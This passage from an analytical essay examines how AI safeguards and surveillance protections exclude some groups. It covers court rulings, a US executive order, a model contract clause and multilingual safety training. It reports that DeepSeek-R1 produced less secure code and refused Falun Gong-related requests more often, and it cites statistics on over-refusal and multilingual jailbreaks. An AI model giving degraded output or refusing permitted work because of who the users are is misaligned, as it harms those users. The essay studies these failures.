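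When the prompt did not describe the customer, 19 per cent of the model's code had security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The researchers also asked for a website for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site but left its administration page open to anyone, which could have exposed the members' personal data. Sites for a football fan club also had some flaws, but they were much milder.

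DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. Its written reasoning sometimes described Falun Gong as a sensitive group and included a plan for the whole task, but the model then refused. The researchers ran the published model without DeepSeek's own filters, so the refusals came from its training.

The finding on refusals is stronger than the one on security flaws, because a refusal is easier to recognise than a flaw. The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a rise, even with 121 descriptions tested. But another model graded the code, and its grades differed from a human expert's on 9 per cent of a small sample. CrowdStrike also sells protection against insecure software. Its researchers found the same pattern in a smaller version of the model, but that version was trained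 on R1's answers, so this is not an independent replication. Other researchers do not appear to have published one.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to follow these rules may have taught it negative associations with the groups. Lawfare, an American security and law site, considers this concern justified. CrowdStrike adds that models from other countries may have their own trigger words, which nobody has looked for as carefully.

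If the finding holds up, these groups get worse treatment because of who they are, which is closer to the colonial exemption than anything in the tests of American models. The flawed code may do more damage than the refusals, because a Falun Gong member who gets a refusal can use another model, while a Uyghur group that gets a working website has no reason to suspect that strangers can read its membership list.

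## Measures that could extend AI protections to the people left out

No single measure would protect everyone whom AI safeguards now leave out. A Kenyan whose phone records the Pentagon buys needs a change in American law or in a contract, while a Somali speaker whose neighbours can get harmful answers more easily in Somali than in English needs developers to train and test their models differently. Courts, presidents and developers have made some changes of both kinds, often for reasons unrelated to AI, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

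### Court rulings on foreign surveillance

In 2016 Germany passed its first law on how its foreign intelligence service, the BND, taps foreign communications. The BND had to filter out and delete messages involving Germans or anyone in Germany. But it could search messages between foreigners abroad for anything useful to German foreign policy, without suspecting anyone in particular. A civil rights society and several media organisations brought a case against the law, and the complainants were mostly journalists reporting on human rights abuses, according to GFF's *BND Act on worldwide mass surveillance*.

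In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press protect foreigners in other countries against German surveillance. The constitution binds German state authority to fundamental rights, and the judges found nothing in it that confines this duty to German territory. The court's press release, *In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service’s powers to conduct surveillance* (2020), adds that rights would otherwise fail to keep up as technology extends what a state can do abroad.

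The law also failed a formal requirement. A German statute must name the fundamental rights it restricts, so that legislators know which rights they are limiting. Parliament had not named the privacy of telecommunications because it assumed that foreigners abroad had no such right.

The ruling did not give foreigners the same protection as Germans. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) state that protection abroad can differ from protection at home. The BND may still search foreign messages in bulk, because it has no police powers and intelligence is harder to gather abroad. It does not have to tell people abroad that it has watched them. In return, the court required limits on the volume, geographic area and purposes of surveillance, special protection for lawyers and journalists, and continuous independent oversight.

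Parliament rewrote the law in 2021 and created an independent control council that includes former judges. The new law caps bulk collection at 30 per cent of existing telecommunications networks. That cap is so high that it prohibits little beyond the "global and sweeping surveillance" that the court had already said the constitution does not allow.

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in September 2023 on narrower grounds. Joshua Wieder, an American in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian in Berlin, believed Britain might have intercepted their messages in bulk. They were among more than 600 people, most of them living outside Britain, who complained to Britain's surveillance tribunal during a Privacy International campaign. In 2016 the tribunal dismissed both men's human rights claims because they lived abroad.

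Britain accepted that it would have breached the right to privacy if the men had been within its jurisdiction, according to PILA's *European Court of Human Rights rules that the United Kingdom’s bulk interception* (2023). The dispute was about where the harm took place. The government argued that an invasion of privacy happens wherever the affected person is. The judges compared it to a house search. If police search a home in London while the owner is in Spain, the search still takes place in Britain. They held in the European Court of Human Rights' *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023) that the interference occurs where an agency intercepts, searches, examines and uses the messages.

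That reasoning covers many people. A British review in 2015 estimated that between 10 and 25 per cent of the world's international phone and internet traffic passed through Britain in undersea cables. But because the reasoning depends on where the agency works, a state that both intercepted and analysed messages on foreign soil could argue that the judgment did not apply. The German court avoided this problem by protecting foreigners whether the BND operated from Germany or from abroad.

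The two men gained little. The European Court of Human Rights treated its finding of a violation as sufficient redress for the harm to their privacy, and Britain had already replaced the interception law at issue. The tribunal had considered their claims under ordinary British law, though it told them only that it had not ruled in their favour, so Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders* slightly overstates the case in saying that the tribunal had refused to investigate their complaints. The judgment matters more for later complainants, since British courts must take it into account before they turn someone away for living abroad.

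Neither court banned bulk interception, and neither has any power over the United States. But rulings like these can limit how AI is used when a contract permits only lawful uses. If OpenAI sold its models to the BND "for all lawful purposes", the contract would rule out uses that violated the German court's protections for foreigners.

### American orders that protect foreigners

In January 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA, President Obama extended some protection to foreigners through Presidential Policy Directive 28. It limited the use of data intercepted in bulk to six purposes and allowed agencies to keep or share a foreigner's personal information only if they could do the same with comparable information about an American. President Biden replaced these safeguards with Executive Order 14086 in October 2022, according to the White House's *National Security Memorandum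 on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022).

Biden's 2022 order, *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities*, requires agencies to weigh the privacy of all persons "regardless of their nationality or wherever they might reside". Agencies may intercept communications only for one of twelve objectives, and the intrusion must be proportionate. They may not intercept communications to suppress dissent or to disadvantage people for their ethnicity or religion. They may collect in bulk only if targeted collection cannot reasonably produce the information.

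Some objectives are broad, such as understanding "political instability", which could justify reading the messages of politicians in Nairobi during a disputed election. The president can add objectives and keep them secret if publication would endanger national security. The order covers only signals intelligence, which broadly means intercepted communications, so it probably does not limit what the military does with location records bought from brokers, the data that the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about.

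The order also allows some foreigners to complain. An official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, investigates first. The complainant can then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and whose rulings bind the agencies. A special advocate with a security clearance argues for the complainant's interest. Every complainant gets the same final answer, that reviewers either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy, and never learns which.

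Only people whose data reached the United States from a "qualifying state" can use this system. The Attorney General may designate a state if its laws protect Americans' data in its intelligence work, it permits commercial data transfers with the United States, and the designation serves American national interests. So far the designations cover the EU, its partners in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. A Kenyan student in Paris can complain about messages that went from France to an American server, but her sister in Nairobi generally cannot use the system. The order's other safeguards apply to both of them.

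The first condition works like a reciprocity clause. It is stricter than the 1899 clause in one respect, because the Attorney General decides which states to list and can later remove them. Any state could join the 1899 bullet ban by notifying the Dutch government in writing.

The system opened in July 2023 and had received one qualifying complaint by November 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, 2025), which reviews American intelligence work. ODNI reported receiving its first such complaint in 2024. If this was the same one, it had been pending for more than ten months, and PCLOB could not yet certify that the system worked. People rarely know that an agency has read their messages, and the standard reply gives them little reason to ask, so one complaint from a region of some 500 million people does not prove that they are content.

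There is also little sign that the order reduced surveillance. Uren (2026), in *Supreme Court Undermines Section 702*, doubts that American collection has changed much in recent years. ODNI reported that the number of Section 702 targets rose again in 2025. The order may have improved how agencies choose those targets or how long they keep data, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

### Whether the American safeguards will last

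Biden's order was still in force in November 2026, but the bodies that oversee it are weaker. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of PCLOB, leaving one member and no quorum. Dismissed members sued, and in July 2025 an appeals court ruled for the government for the time being, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. PCLOB's staff have continued to publish reviews.

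In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, without cause. The ruling matters in Europe because EU law lets companies send personal data abroad only where protection is essentially equivalent to Europe's. More than 3,700 organisations use the current transfer agreement with the United States, the Data Privacy Framework, which relies on both the commission and Biden's order. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier agreements, in 2015 and 2020, after challenges by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems.

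Schrems, whose group noyb titled its reaction *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, contends that no independent authority in the American executive can be constitutional after the ruling. Christakis, Propp and Swire reply in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the ruling stops Congress from protecting officials against dismissal, whereas the review court's independence comes from a regulation by which the executive bound itself. The Supreme Court has long held that the executive must obey its own regulations while they stand. The ruling also left open whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts from dismissal.

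The legal argument is convincing, but it supports only modest security for foreigners. The Attorney General can amend the regulation after a public procedure, and a president can revoke the order, so their protection depends on an administration choosing to keep both.

A European ruling could come first. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies collect data in bulk without prior approval. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. According to Lawfare, it held that review after collection was enough. He appealed on 31 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge*, and has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the decision behind the framework.

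As of 19 November 2026, he was still waiting for a ruling, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. Europe's data protection authorities had asked the Commission in July to review the framework, and Schrems was preparing another case. EU and US officials said they were confident the framework would survive.

This history fits the retaliation model. The EU could not spy on Americans as widely as the NSA spied on Europeans, but its courts could cut off data transfers that American companies needed. That threat raised *s*, the penalty from outside, and Europeans gained a right to complain. Kenya has no comparable threat to make. It benefited from the parts of the order written for everyone but got no access to the part that can produce a binding decision. Bargaining by a strong outsider can therefore help weaker ones,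 though in this case it did not give them the same protection.

### Rewriting a surveillance clause

An AI company can protect foreigners without waiting for a court or a president. Suppose its contract with a government contains this invented clause: "The customer will not use the model for bulk surveillance of our citizens." Deleting "of our citizens" would remove the written limit but leave "surveillance" undefined, and lawyers could still argue that it excludes searches of data the government already holds. A fuller version might read:

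1. The customer will not use the model, or any tool built with it, to collect, search or analyse personal data in bulk. This applies to people of any nationality in any place, however the customer obtained the data.
2. An analysis is "in bulk" unless the customer selected each person it examines beforehand, for recorded reasons specific to that person.
3. The customer may examine data about a selected person if an independent official has found reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in a planned attack, espionage or illegal arms dealing. Each approval lasts 90 days.
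4. The customer will log every use and let a security-cleared reviewer, acceptable to both parties, inspect the logs.

This clause would bar an agency from asking the model to work out where every phone owner in Nairobi or Ohio sleeps. Once it had approval, the agency could read the messages of a suspected arms dealer in either place. It could also check whether the dealer's number appeared in a purchased database, because it would be looking for one selected person, but it could not ask which of a million residents behaved most like an arms dealer.

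That last restriction is the main drawback, because agencies search large collections partly to find suspects they don't yet know about. The German court allowed such searches abroad for this reason, so the clause is stricter than German constitutional law. It could also stop an army from using phone signals to detect soldiers gathering near a border, unless the parties added an exception for enemy forces. A company that found the clause too strict could permit some bulk searches under the German conditions and apply those conditions equally to everyone.

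A reviewer could catch many breaches by comparing the number of people in the logs with the number of approvals. If an agency has approval to examine 40 people and the model has processed records on two million, something is wrong. Random checks can find smaller breaches. If a share *p* of all sessions breaks the rule and the reviewer reads *n* sessions chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

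1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one session in a hundred contains a breach and a reviewer reads 300 sessions, the chance of finding at least one breach is about 95 per cent. If one in a thousand does, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. Both figures assume that the logs are complete and that the reviewer recognises a breach on reading it. If the model runs on government servers that the company cannot see, the customer could leave the worst sessions out of the logs.

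Irion expects contractual safeguards to fail and thinks only restraints built into a model would reliably deter mass surveillance. But a model trained to refuse mass surveillance could miss it, because a request to find out where one phone's owner sleeps looks the same whether it is the only such request or one of a million. Trained refusals would therefore still need monitoring by someone who can see the requests as a whole.

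A government has reasons to refuse the clause, which would require it to let an outsider read secret logs, accept limits that its legislature never passed, and give up searches that its rivals continue to run. It can also change suppliers. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the day it turned against Anthropic, whose proposed limit on surveillance protected only Americans. If only one company insisted on the broader clause, it might lose the contract and protect nobody. The clause would work better if a legislature required it in every purchase of AI, or if the government had no equally good alternative supplier.

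Irion also wants the EU to insist that the United States protect Europeans' data as it protects Americans' data. The data transfer agreements show that this kind of bargaining can succeed, but on its own it would add Europeans to the protected group and leave Kenyans outside it. Her other proposal, binding rules among many states on the use of AI for surveillance, would cover Kenyans if Kenya joined and the rules had no reciprocity clause.

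### Training and testing in more languages

Developers can reduce uneven refusals without anyone else's consent, and early experiments were encouraging. In *Aya Model*, Üstün and colleagues (2024) gave an open model covering 101 languages extra training on safe answers to harmful requests, which a model had generated in several languages. Human experts judged that this cut harmful answers to adversarial requests by 78 to 89 per cent. The figure covers only harmful requests, so it does not show whether Aya also began to refuse harmless ones.

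In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a version of ChatGPT on safety examples that it had generated and translated itself. The model gave fewer unsafe answers, but it became less useful on ordinary questions as they increased the share of safety examples. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

Anthropic's results by language allow a more recent comparison, though not a controlled one, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differ in much more than their safety training. The extra over-refusal in Arabic almost disappeared in Mythos Preview, the newer model, which made it more useful to Arabic speakers. But the share of harmful requests that the model failed to handle safely rose from 0.29 to 2.10 per cent in Arabic and from 1.63 to 2.36 per cent in English, so Arabic speakers lost most of their lead in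 safety. Equal treatment can come from weakening the better-protected group's safeguards as well as from strengthening those of other groups.

Models can often recognise harmful requests in languages with little training text, yet answer them anyway. Developers may therefore only have to train a model to refuse the requests it already recognises as harmful, rather than teach it the whole language again. Where the model does not understand the request, developers need more text in that language and more native speakers.

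Publishing results by group and language would show outsiders where safeguards need fixing. Khorramrouz and Levy's test of 41 target groups used 32,800 English prompts. Repeating it in ten languages would take 328,000 prompts, a small job for a company that serves millions of users a day. Checking the answers takes more work because automatic judges can miss harmful text that follows a warning. A developer could have native speakers check 500 answers per language, then publish the harmful compliance and over-refusal rates for the worst-served group, since an average would hide them.

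Nobody appears to have shown that publishing separate figures for each language makes models fairer. Attackers can also use the figures to choose which language to try, so a developer might reasonably fix a serious gap before announcing it. Publication is also up to the company. Anthropic, for example, gave separate figures for seven languages in April 2026 but a combined figure for Fable 5.1 in September.

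### Comparison with the widening of weapons law

Weapons law came to protect more people through universal wording, outside enforcement and giving a vote to people whom earlier treaties had excluded. Universal wording is the easiest of these to copy. The German ruling and the rewritten clause protect people of any nationality, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Biden's order resembles both old and new treaties, because its limits on surveillance cover everyone but its complaints system is open only to people from countries that reciprocate.

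The enforcement of chemical weapons bans is harder to copy. Inspectors could count shells and watch workers destroy them, but a government can't destroy its capacity for AI surveillance in the same way, because the same model can profile a city's residents, translate documents and write software. Inspectors could check how much data an agency keeps, which the German limits on volume make possible in principle, or read its logs. Both require access to secrets that no large intelligence service has opened to foreign inspectors.

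Secrecy also makes it harder for the people affected to complain. Villagers in the Rif knew that aircraft had dropped gas on them, and doctors could see the burns, but a woman in Nairobi may never learn that a model has profiled her. Wieder and Guarnieri succeeded partly because the European court let them sue without proof that Britain had read their messages. American federal courts usually require evidence of a concrete injury, which is one reason the Biden administration had to create a separate review court.

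People left out of AI protections have gained some say in AI, but less than newly independent states gained in the 1970s. Journalists and foreign residents have won cases in European courts. Kenya took part in joint government tests of AI models in ten languages, and could help decide which harms count as serious in Swahili. But it still has no vote on an American contract or on how Anthropic trains its models.

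Trained refusals are the AI safeguard that differs most clearly from the colonial weapons bans. States took from 1899 to 2010 to make using expanding bullets against rebels an international crime, and the crime still binds only states that accept it. A developer that finds its model helps with attacks on Taoists can retrain it and protect Taoists everywhere within months, with no treaty and no loss to its own country's security. The developer can also undo the change in the next version without telling anyone.
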